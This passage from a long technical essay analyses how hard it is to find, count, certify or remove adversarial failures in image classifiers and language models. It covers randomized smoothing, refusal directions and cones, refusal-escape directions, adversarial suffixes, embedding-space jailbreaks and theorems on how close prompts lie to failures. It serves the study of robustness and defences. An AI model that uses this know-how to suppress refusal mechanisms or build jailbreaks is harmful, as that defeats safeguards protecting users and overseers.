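- about 10^75 tests for d = 250;
- about 10^921 tests for d = 3,060.

A program that checks 10,000 pictures a second would finish the first job in about an hour. No computer could finish the other two.

The true covering number may be higher than the lower bound, but it is at most (2R/r + 1)^d, or 5^d in these examples. We can show this by placing test points in the large ball one at a time, each more than r from all the others, until no more fit. Every input in the ball is then within r of a test point, because otherwise another would fit. Balls of radius r/2 around the test points don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius R + r/2, so comparing volumes again gives the upper limit. For the L-infinity norm, the lower bound is exact in these examples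 because the balls are cubes, which stack without gaps. Covering all inputs within the usual limit of 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture takes 2^3,072 cubes half as wide as that region, or about 10^925.

These figures are very sensitive to the ratio R/r. If R is only 1% larger than r, the bound for 3,060 dimensions falls from 10^921 to about 10^13, and the bound for 250 dimensions falls to 12. If r is at least as large as R, one test is enough in any number of dimensions.

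Putting a measured dimension straight into the formula is also risky. The values 250 and 3,060 are the participation ratios that Salvatore and colleagues found for the class regions of the most robust networks and of a standard one. A participation ratio depends on how evenly a region spreads, whereas a covering number depends on how many directions are wider than r. For example, stretching a 3,072-dimensional ball of radius 2r about 14-fold in one direction lowers its participation ratio to about 250 but raises the volume bound 14-fold. So a robust network's region might need far more than 10^75 tests.

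The number of cubes of a fixed size needed to fill a region grows with dimension even when the region's volume shrinks. In d dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.5 has a volume of 0.5^d, but filling it takes 2^d cubes half as wide.

### Four aims

The covering bound is about examining every failing input, which red teams rarely attempt. Dimension affects their other aims differently:

| Aim | Effect of a high-dimensional failing region | What the cost mainly depends on |
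|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Helps, if the region is also wide | How far away the region is, and whether the model's outputs point towards it |
| Estimate a failure rate | Irrelevant | The rate itself and the number of random draws |
| List all failures | Hurts exponentially | The region's width compared with the reach of one test |
| Remove all failures | Hurts if each repair fixes only nearby inputs; may be irrelevant otherwise | How far a repair or a proof generalises |

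"List" here means examining failing inputs one neighbourhood at a time. Listing the kinds of failure is a different task, because one kind can fill the whole region.

### Finding one failure

A high dimension makes it easier to find one input in a region. In Fort and colleagues' random-slice experiments, adjusting at most 72 numbers was enough to find a CIFAR-10 picture that the network put in a chosen class with high confidence.

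They also derive the expected distance between two random flat subspaces whose dimensions, a and b, add up to less than D. It is proportional to √((D − a − b)/D). A single picture has dimension zero, so by this formula a flat region with 3,060 dimensions is about 16 times closer to it than one with ten. Real regions are bounded, which weakens the effect, but a region with more dimensions is still easier to reach.

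However, the ambient dimension can make the search harder for a tester who can't compute gradients. A tester with access to the network's weights can get the slope for all 3,072 numbers from one backward pass, which takes roughly as much compute as a few ordinary evaluations. A tester who sees only the outputs needs 3,073 evaluations to estimate the same slopes by changing one number at a time.

### Dimension is not probability

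Suppose a model fails only inside a cube with sides of 0.1 at the centre of CIFAR-10's picture space. The cube extends in all 3,072 directions, but its volume is 0.1^3,072, or 10^−3,072. A tester drawing a billion random pictures every second since the Big Bang would have drawn about 4 × 10^26, and the expected number of failures among them would be less than 10^−3,045.

A guided search could still reach the cube quickly. If the model's output shows how many of the 3,072 numbers are already in the failing range, the tester can adjust one number at a time. Ten evenly spaced values always include one in the range, so the search takes at most 30,720 tests. But if the output shows nothing until every number is in the range, as with a hidden trigger that works like a password, a guided search does no better than a random one.

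This cube is so narrow that a small random slice would almost certainly miss it. Its effective dimension, as Fort and colleagues define it, is only about 57 when measured from a typical picture of static, so a slice would need roughly 3,015 dimensions to hit it.

Estimating a failure rate doesn't involve the shape of the region at all. If a model fails on a share p of inputs and a tester draws n of them independently, the standard error of the estimate is

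√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 10,000 random draws and a true failure rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.1 percentage points, whether an input consists of three numbers or 150,528. The draws have to come from the distribution that the tester cares about. Failures found by a guided search don't give a rate, because the search favors inputs that are likely to fail.

Very rare failures are a problem for this method because of their low probability, not their dimension. If the failure rate is one in a billion, a tester needs about a billion draws to expect a single failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers need to estimate the frequency of catastrophic inputs even when they are too rare for a red team to find. Users may later reach inputs that the red team never considered, or search for them with more resources.

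### When a test reaches beyond its neighbourhood

The covering bound assumes that testing one input gives no information about inputs more than r away, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose a model fails on everything beyond a flat boundary, and the tester knows the boundary is flat. Starting from one failing input, the tester draws lines to 3,072 inputs that the model gets right and finds where each line crosses the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment that contains the crossing. Twenty halvings locate a crossing to about one part in a million, and 3,072 crossings are normally enough to locate the boundary. After about 61,000 tests, the tester knows every input the model fails on.

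The boundaries of real networks are curved, so testers need some other knowledge of their shape. One option is a limit on how fast the output can change. Let f(x) be a score that is positive when a network gives one answer and negative when it gives another, and suppose that the score never changes by more than K per unit of distance. K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The answer at x then can't change within a distance of

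|f(x)|/K.

This gives r a definite value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that divides the input space into boxes and runs one test in each. If the boxes are small enough for the network's Lipschitz constant, the tests amount to an exhaustive search with a guarantee. But the number of boxes still grows exponentially with dimension. Avoiding that growth requires an r as large as the region of interest, so that one calculation covers the whole region. Certification aims to do this by proving that a model's answer stays the same everywhere within a stated distance of a given input.

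Calculating a useful K is difficult. The simplest bound multiplies the limits for the separate layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, even if the network never stretches the distance between two actual inputs that much. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from operations that never increase distances, which keeps K at 1. The largest ImageNet network, with about two billion parameters, classifies 57.0% of photographs correctly, and for 41.2% it is both correct and provably stable within an L2 distance of 36/255, or 0.14. For a version trained for a radius of 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%.

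### Certification with random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee that this provides. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network chooses the winning class on a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then the vote can't change within an L2 distance of

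σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the sphere theorem. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 1.16. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker who moves the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Among all classifiers that choose the winning class on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For that classifier, the share of votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
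4. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The dimension drops out because only the noise along δ matters, and its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of other directions. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 moves each copy a distance of about 194, but a step of length 1 shifts all the copies by only two standard deviations in the direction of the step.

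The same expression earlier gave a limit of 0.23 on the median distance from noisy copies of a photograph to an error, for σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Smoothing the same network gives a classifier whose answer can't change within a distance of 0.23 of the photograph. The original network still has errors nearby, but they are too rare to change the majority vote.

### How far certificates reach

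Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each picture. The table compares ImageNet results, in per cent:

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | – | 49 | 37 | 19 |
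| Fixed noise of 0.5, as tested by Sun and colleagues | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Fixed noise of 1, as tested by Sun and colleagues | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise chosen for each picture, Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Choosing the noise for each picture is a compromise, and at every radius in the table one of the fixed levels does slightly better.

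The zero in the table comes from sampling. Nobody can compute p exactly, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 noisy copies and allow a 0.1% chance of error. Even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Doubling that limit without changing σ would take about 9 × 10^10 copies. On CIFAR-10, standard smoothing with 10,000 copies took 14 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so the larger sample would take about four years per picture.

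A radius of 1 is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that it allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel value or 8 steps in each of a thousand. If the change is spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, each pixel value can change by less than one step.

High dimension does hurt certification against L-infinity limits. To cover an L-infinity limit of 8/255, an L2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 but 12.2 on ImageNet. At a radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues certify only 8.8% of pictures, whereas the top network on RobustBench withstands the known attacks on 73.7%. This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, since the ball also contains many changes that the L-infinity limit forbids. But Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the L-infinity radius smoothing can guarantee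 shrinks in proportion to 1/√D for any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every number, with a fixed variance.

Larger pictures sometimes tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues observe, which offsets part of this loss. If each pixel becomes a 4 by 4 block of identical pixels, averaging the block reduces the noise to a quarter, so the developer can use four times as much noise and keep the same L-infinity radius. The loss remains when the additional pixels contain detail that the classifier needs.

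A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within a given distance, not that the answer is right, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A classifier that calls everything a cat would get a certificate for every picture. An adversarial example can also get one if the network misclassifies most noisy copies of it. And a guarantee about small changes to pixel values usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the whole picture.

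Researchers have begun to extend smoothing beyond images. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine images and text, and uses classifiers that flag unsafe inputs as an example. Any such guarantee still depends on a limit on how much the attacker changes the input, and a person writing a jailbreak doesn't have to stay within that limit.

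### Repairs that generalise

Developers can also try to remove failures without a proof, by training on the ones that testers find. In the flat-boundary example, changing a single parameter moves the boundary, which changes the model's answer on an enormous number of inputs at once. This approach would be hopeless in thousands of dimensions if every repair fixed only a small ball around one input.

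Adversarial training shows that real repairs also generalise far beyond the inputs used in training. A training run can include only a negligible share of the altered pictures that the usual limit allows, yet the best CIFAR-10 network withstands the known attacks on nearly three quarters of test pictures.

How well training on known failures protects a model against other attacks depends on which failures the developers choose. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on these attacks, cites an experiment where the attacks added to the training data clustered around two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks not used in training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

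## What dimensions have been measured in language models?

Nobody appears to have measured the dimension of the set of prompts that jailbreak a language model. Salvatore and colleagues measured class regions for images, but for text they only conjecture that exponentially many gibberish sequences probably lead a model to any given next token. Other researchers have measured how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate with a given amount of input, and how many directions inside a model control whether it refuses.

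A simple count makes the conjecture plausible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens but only 100,000 possible next tokens, so each next token has an average of 10^95 prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. The average doesn't show that every token has that many prompts, or that the model predicts it with confidence. A jailbreak also requires a harmful reply, not just one particular token.

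### Why prompts are harder to measure than pictures

A researcher could get a dimension above zero by placing prompts in the continuous space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model substitutes for tokens in its first step. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, uses 3,584 numbers per token. A prompt of 20 tokens is a point in a space of 71,680 dimensions, while a prompt of 21 tokens lies in a different space, of 75,264 dimensions. Jailbreaks range from one line to many pages, so they don't all lie in one space as the same-sized pictures fed to a classifier do.

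Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. If they count changed tokens, a prompt is close to a version with "not" inserted, which can mean the opposite, and can be far from a paraphrase that has the same meaning but shares no tokens. A prompt's nearest neighbours therefore depend on whether the researcher counts changed tokens, compares embeddings or compares meanings.

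*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences, describes a test that varies how many embedding coordinates an attacker controls, such as 112 of each token's 3,584. Without a further restriction, attacks in embedding space succeeded almost every time against every defence, and they barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. Jailbreaks in this space therefore lie very close to prompts that the model refuses, much as adversarial pictures lie close to ordinary ones. But nearly all points in embedding space correspond to no text, so someone who can only type text can't reach them, and a dimension measured there could greatly exaggerate what users can do.

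Counting prompts avoids the need for coordinates. Suppose that one in a billion 20-token prompts jailbreaks a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That makes 10^91 prompts, as many as if the attacker could choose 18.2 of the 20 tokens freely, so the set has a codimension of 1.8 tokens. But this codimension is just the failure rate in other units, so it doesn't show whether the prompts form one large cluster or are scattered everywhere.

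### How much input it takes to dictate the output

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, compared the amount of input an attacker controls with the amount of output the attacker can dictate. Fort had earlier led the random-slice study of image classifiers. In the new experiments, the attacker could change the embeddings of the first few tokens in a random text and tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The length t at which success fell to 50% grew roughly in proportion to the number a of embeddings under the attacker's control:

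t = κa.

In Pythia-1.4b, controlling one embedding was enough to dictate about 124 tokens, and controlling eight was enough to dictate about 910.

To compare models, Fort converted both sides to bits. Each number in an embedding takes up 16 bits, so an embedding of d numbers holds 16d bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, which is about 15.6 for these models. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits the attacker has to control for each bit of output:

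χ = 16d / (κ log₂V).

For Pythia-1.4b, d is 2,048 and the best estimate of κ is 128.4. At 16 bits per dimension, one embedding holds 32,768 bits. It controls about 2,005 bits of output, so the resistance is 16.3 bits of embedding per bit of output.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per embedding | Output tokens per embedding (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
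| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |

Fort gives the range as roughly 16 to 25 bits, which fits the Pythia family but not the other three models. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and number of dimensions, but their resistances differ by almost a factor of two, so something other than dimension must affect resistance.

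The figure of 16 bits also depends on how the numbers are stored. Fort suspects that trained models don't use the full precision of each number. In Pythia-1.4b, the attacker needs 16 embedding numbers to dictate one token, which carries 15.6 bits, so each number controls about one bit. A resistance of 16 could therefore mostly reflect unused precision.

These results resemble the random-slice measurements when counted in dimensions instead of bits. In those measurements, at most 72 dimensions were enough to reach any CIFAR-10 class. Here, an attacker needs to control 15 to 48 embedding numbers per output token, depending on the model. If the embeddings that lead to one chosen token form a set of codimension 16, those that lead to a chosen pair should have codimension 32, because codimensions add when sets intersect. That would explain why the length of the dictated text grows linearly. These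 results are probably the closest equivalent of the image measurements for language models, but they concern exact wording in small models without refusal training.

Fort tested token attacks only on Pythia-70m, by searching for replacements for the first tokens of a 40-token text. Dictating one output token took about 12 replacements, two took 17 and four took 33. Averaged over the three cases, an attack needs about 8.3 input tokens per output token, so dictating a ten-token sentence would take about 83. Because the input and output are both tokens, the resistance is also 8.3 bits per bit, compared with 21.7 for attacks on embeddings in the same model. The search chose one token at a time and could have missed shorter attacks, so the true resistance may be lower.

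A jailbreak usually only has to switch a model from refusing to answering, because the model then generates the reply itself. At 8.3 bits of input per bit of output, an attacker would need to control about half a token to change that yes-or-no decision. Nobody can jailbreak a well-trained model with so little input, so attack resistance is a poor guide to how hard a refusal is to overcome.

### Does a mismatch in dimensions cause attacks?

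Fort hypothesizes that adversarial attacks arise because the input has many more dimensions than the output. In image classification on CIFAR-10, the usual limit on changes to an image leaves an attacker about 12,600 bits of choice, while a label with ten possible values takes 3.3 bits. For language models, the hypothesis predicts that attacks on tokens should be weaker than attacks on embeddings by the ratio of bits in an embedding to bits in a token. In Pythia-70m, embedding attacks were about 200 times stronger than token attacks. Token attacks were about 2.6 times stronger than predicted, which is fairly close for a gap that large.

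The linear law is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker can never dictate more information in the output than they control in the input. Any model that uses its inputs reasonably evenly would show something similar. A mismatch leaves room for attacks, but whether they exist depends on what the model does with its input. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every input has a huge mismatch but no adversarial examples.

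Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a limit on the number of outputs for transformers, the design behind most language models. They assume that a model can't distinguish numbers closer together than some precision ε, and that all embeddings lie within a radius r. A prompt of m embeddings with d numbers each can then take at most

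(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

distinguishable values. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each value leads to one output. There are V^n sequences of n tokens, so once V^n is larger than this limit, no prompt of that length can produce all of them.

Suppose that d is 1,000, 1 + 2r/ε is 10 and V is 100,000. One embedding can then take 10^1,000 values, and there are 10^(5n) sequences of n tokens. These numbers are equal at n = 200, which is the limit. At 201 tokens, at most one sequence in 100,000 is reachable, and each further token divides that share by 100,000.

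Meyer and colleagues tested this by optimizing embeddings to reproduce target texts. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, success stayed high up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. This critical length grew almost linearly with the number of embeddings, from one to five. Across seven models, their most refined limit was between about 5 and 11 times the measured value. They could reproduce longer passages from books than random strings, probably because the model can predict part of a natural text by itself.

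This limit doesn't help a developer rule out harmful output, because most of the unreachable sequences are long random strings, while harmful replies are ordinary prose. The limit also applies only to the number of different outputs, not to the number of prompts that lead to each one.

### Directions that control refusal

Dimension is easier to measure inside a language model. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the list has the same length whatever the prompt. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who proposed that a single direction in the space of activations determines whether a model refuses. This refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Suppressing it makes the model answer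 requests it would otherwise refuse, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Successful jailbreaks appear to act on the same direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied six kinds of jailbreak prompt, including nonsense suffixes, role play and persuasion, and found that all six weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 nonsense suffixes for each of four models. The suffixes that transferred to other requests were mainly those that pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. Shifts at right angles to it had a smaller effect, which varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer.

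Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal involves more than one direction. They searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of combinations of several orthogonal directions with no negative weights, a shape similar to the one formed by the adversarial directions around an MNIST digit. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

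Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that more of the samples had little effect as the number of dimensions grew. The count of five therefore depends on the cutoff for excluding weak directions. Effectiveness declined more slowly in larger Qwen models, which have more activations per token, and in the smallest Gemma model the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four. The researchers acknowledge that their search could also have missed other regions that control refusal.

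Orthogonal directions are also not always separate mechanisms. Suppressing one direction in the early layers often weakened an orthogonal one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that don't affect each other anywhere in the network, and found several. Each new one had less effect than the last, but suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one. They also showed that text can affect at least one of these directions, using suffixes that weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

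*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) argues that models with more activations per token are easier to manipulate, because abstract concepts then line up with single directions. Teo and colleagues tested this with emotions, not refusal, and found that linear classifiers generalized better in models with more than 2,000 activations per token. These models also differed in size and training, so the number of activations may not be the cause. Compressing the activations did make models harder to manipulate through a safety direction, although one version of this defence removed much of the model's ability on unfamiliar tasks. This kind of manipulation requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

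### Building in more directions

Coalson and Hong found that suppressing a single refusal direction was enough to sharply increase the share of harmful answers in four ordinary models. If existing models have several refusal directions, one might have expected the others to keep working.

They then trained models to have redundant refusal directions over ten rounds. In each round, the method finds a direction that currently controls refusal, blocks it and all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Across five models and the six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% for the original models. The best of four competing defences reached 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but it refused more harmless requests. An attack that scrambles word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the larger Gemma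 model after training.

In Llama3-8B, suppressing all ten directions at once increased harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong repeated the training but blocked only the latest direction in each round, the same test raised harmful answers to 97%.

The number ten comes from the number of training rounds, so it isn't necessarily the dimension of these models' refusal mechanism. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, and activations along the other five were close to zero. The model also kept refusing with all ten suppressed, so something outside them must have been producing the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may create nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't find.

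### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study refusal-escape directions in the input embeddings. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to a harmful prompt's embeddings that moves the model from refusing toward answering without changing how it interprets the request. They compute it by taking the change that most affects the decision to refuse and removing the part that also affects the model's interpretation. Nothing would remain after this step if the model's refusals depended only on the harm in a request.

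They prove that a developer can't always eliminate these directions without side effects. If the adjustment that eliminates them around harmful prompts differs from the one that preserves good answers to harmless prompts, no setting of the model's weights can achieve both exactly. The theorem also assumes that the functions involved are smooth, and it doesn't rule out making the directions very weak.

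The experiments covered five models and five kinds of jailbreak, with 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination. For each pair, Chen and colleagues followed a straight line in embedding space from the refused prompt to the jailbreak. Many points in the first half of the line already produced a harmful answer, as did some within the first 5%. The refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift toward answering along the line.

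That last result may follow partly from the method. Chen and colleagues represented the model's interpretation of harm by a single direction, and removing one direction from a space with tens of thousands of dimensions usually leaves most of a change intact. They also represented the decision to refuse by a single direction, so the refusal-escape directions at any point could span at most one dimension. The experiments therefore show that such directions exist under these choices, but they don't measure how many there are.

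### Probes that fail on new attacks

Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks don't all work the same way. Kirch, Field and Casper, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts on one model, Gemma-7B-IT, using 35 attack methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the test data came from the same methods as the training data, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a nonlinear one 87%. On attack methods left out of the training data, accuracy fell to 64% and 59% on average, where guessing would give 50%.

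Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different nonlinear features of prompts, but the drop in accuracy has another possible explanation. The best method succeeded 83% of the time and the median method 4%, and each method's prompts formed their own cluster in the activations. A probe could therefore have scored well by identifying the method and learning how often it works, which would not help with an unfamiliar method.

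A second experiment, which used the probes to adjust the model's activations directly, is better evidence for nonlinear mechanisms. Adjustments guided by the nonlinear probe raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 74%, while those guided by the linear probe raised it to only 26%. However, the experiment tested a single model, and the probes read only one of its layers.

*TERM* (2026) also found that families of jailbreaks spread over several regions of activation space and overlapped with harmless prompts. That evidence comes from two-dimensional maps, which distort distances, and the paper describes it as qualitative.

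These findings are compatible with a shared refusal direction. Attacks may affect a model's early processing in different ways but eventually weaken the same signal. A probe trained on one layer could then detect the differences, while the suppression experiments reflect the common effect. Nobody has yet tested this by tracing many attack methods through every layer of the same model.

### One direction, many prompts

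A vast number of prompts can switch off a refusal mechanism that has very few dimensions. Suppose a model has 3,584 activations per token and refuses whenever the activation along one direction is above a threshold. The other 3,583 dimensions don't affect the decision, so the activations at which the model complies fill one side of a flat boundary, a region with all 3,584 dimensions.

Suppose the model has ten such directions and refuses if any of them is above its threshold. If each is below its threshold in half the space, independently of the others, the model complies in 1/1,024 of the space. That region still has 3,584 dimensions. Redundant directions can therefore make compliance much rarer without reducing the dimension of the region where it happens.

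The prompts behind these activations can be just as varied. If one in a billion 20-token prompts falls on the complying side of the boundary, there are 10^91 such prompts, whether the boundary depends on one direction or ten. The model also doesn't have to map them all to the same internal state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) compared prompts that differed only in their separators and had the same correct answer. For translation prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between their internal states grew from 0.7 in the first layer to 4.2 in the last.

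A five-dimensional refusal cone can't be compared directly with a 3,060-dimensional class region. The five dimensions are directions inside a model that change its decision, while most of the 3,060 are ways to vary a picture without changing the classifier's answer.

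## Do the impossibility theorems apply to prompts?

The theorems about spheres and cubes apply to continuous inputs, so they don't directly cover prompts. A similar theorem for strings of tokens implies that nearly every long string is a limited number of token changes away from a failure. However, it assumes that the tokens are independent, and it doesn't account for what the prompt asks for. Most arguments built specifically for language models prove that jailbreaks exist under certain assumptions, but few put a limit on the effort needed to find one.

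### Concentration for strings

The Hamming distance between two strings of the same length is the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose someone writes strings of n tokens by drawing each token independently, and a model fails on a share μ of them. Then all but a share δ of the strings lie within

√(n/2) · (√ln(1/μ) + √ln(1/δ))

changed tokens of a failure. Information theorists call this the blowing-up lemma, and *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) gives it in this two-term form.

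The proof rests on McDiarmid's inequality. Take any function of n independent coordinates whose value changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. The probability that its value is at least t below its average is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same limit holds for values at least t above the average. *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (2026) derives the lemma from this inequality in a few lines:

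1. Let f be the Hamming distance from a string to the nearest failure, and let m be its average. Changing one token changes f by at most 1, so the inequality applies.
2. Failures are the strings with f = 0, which is m below the average. Their probability μ is therefore at most exp(−2m²/n), so m is at most √((n/2) ln(1/μ)).
3. The probability that f is at least t above m is at most exp(−2t²/n). This equals δ when t = √((n/2) ln(1/δ)), and adding the limits on m and t gives the result.

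For n = 1,000, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 22.4 × (2.63 + 2.15), or about 107. So 99% of strings of 1,000 tokens are within 107 changes of a failure. Making failures a million times rarer only raises the limit to 150. But the theorem is useless for short prompts. With 20 tokens and a failure rate of one in a billion, the limit is 21 changes, which is more than the number of tokens in the prompt.

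No general theorem could guarantee that far fewer changes are enough. Suppose half of all tokens are "red", and a model fails on the 0.1% of strings with the most red tokens. Among strings of 1,000 tokens, failures have at least about 549 red tokens, and 99% of all strings have at least 463. A string with 463 red tokens therefore needs 86 changes to become a failure. Other sets of failures take far fewer changes to reach. For example, if a model fails whenever a string begins with one particular token, changing the first token is always enough.

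### Finding a nearby failure

Mahloujifar and colleagues had already shown that their general theorem about concentrated spaces applies to strings of independent tokens, but the theorem proves only that nearby failures exist. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an attacker can find them in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Their method goes through the string from left to right. At each position, it estimates how likely a random completion is to produce a failure and changes the token if that raises the probability enough.

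The original proof required a fairly high failure rate. *Computational Concentration of Measure* extended the proof to much lower rates and matched the blowing-up lemma's limit up to a constant factor. It also proved that no efficient method that tests only strings close to the original can work in general, even though the string being sought is itself close to the original.

A polynomial-time method can still require a lot of computation. Estimating a failure rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 random strings, and the method needs estimates at every position, although they take fewer strings as the rate rises. Someone who would accept any failure could draw random strings and expect to find one in about 1,000 attempts.

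The result also covers only independent coordinates and Hamming distance. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) points out this limitation and formally defines a different kind of robustness, in which nearby failures may exist but no attacker with realistic computing power can find them.

### Does the theorem fit prompts?

Words in a text depend on one another, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens consists of 20 independent paragraphs of 50 tokens, and any change to a paragraph replaces all of it. The theorem then applies with n = 20, and the limit is 15 paragraphs, or up to 750 tokens, instead of the 107 tokens for a text whose tokens are all independent. There are versions of McDiarmid's inequality for dependent data, including one in *On limit theorems for persistent Betti numbers from dependent data* (2019) that uses a matrix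 to measure the dependence, but nobody appears to have estimated such a matrix for prompts.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* also covers text written one token at a time, where each token can depend on all the earlier ones. An attacker who can override some tokens during writing can make nearly every text end in a failure, and the number of overrides grows with n at the same rate as for independent tokens. But the text after each override is generated from the changed token and may change completely, so the final text can differ from the original in far more positions than the attacker overrode.

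The failure rate μ and the share δ must also refer to the same distribution. If the strings are uniformly random, nearly all are gibberish, so their failure rate is little evidence about real requests. If the strings are prompts from real users, a nonsense suffix that nobody has typed may have near-zero probability, and the theorem gives no guarantee when the failure rate is zero.

The biggest problem is that a jailbreak must keep the harmful request intact, and Hamming distance doesn't measure whether it does. At roughly 80 English words, 107 tokens is enough for a complete jailbreak, so the theorem could hold simply because an attacker can overwrite part of a harmless prompt with a harmful one. Hamming distance can also be large when the edit is small, since inserting one token at the start of a prompt shifts all the others and can change the token at nearly every position.

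We can adapt the theorem to prompts by keeping the harmful request fixed and varying only the 1,000 tokens of text around it. If one in 1,000 random surrounding texts makes the model comply, then 99% of surrounding texts are within 107 token changes of one that does. This closeness adds little, because an attacker has no reason to stay near any particular text and, when failures are this common, could try random texts until the model complies.

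### Prompts that bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. The ill-behaved source has weight α before any prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They make two main assumptions:

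- The ill-behaved source has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. For each new sentence from the ill-behaved source, the logarithm of its probability under that source divided by its probability under the other is on average more than β.

They prove that a prompt of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

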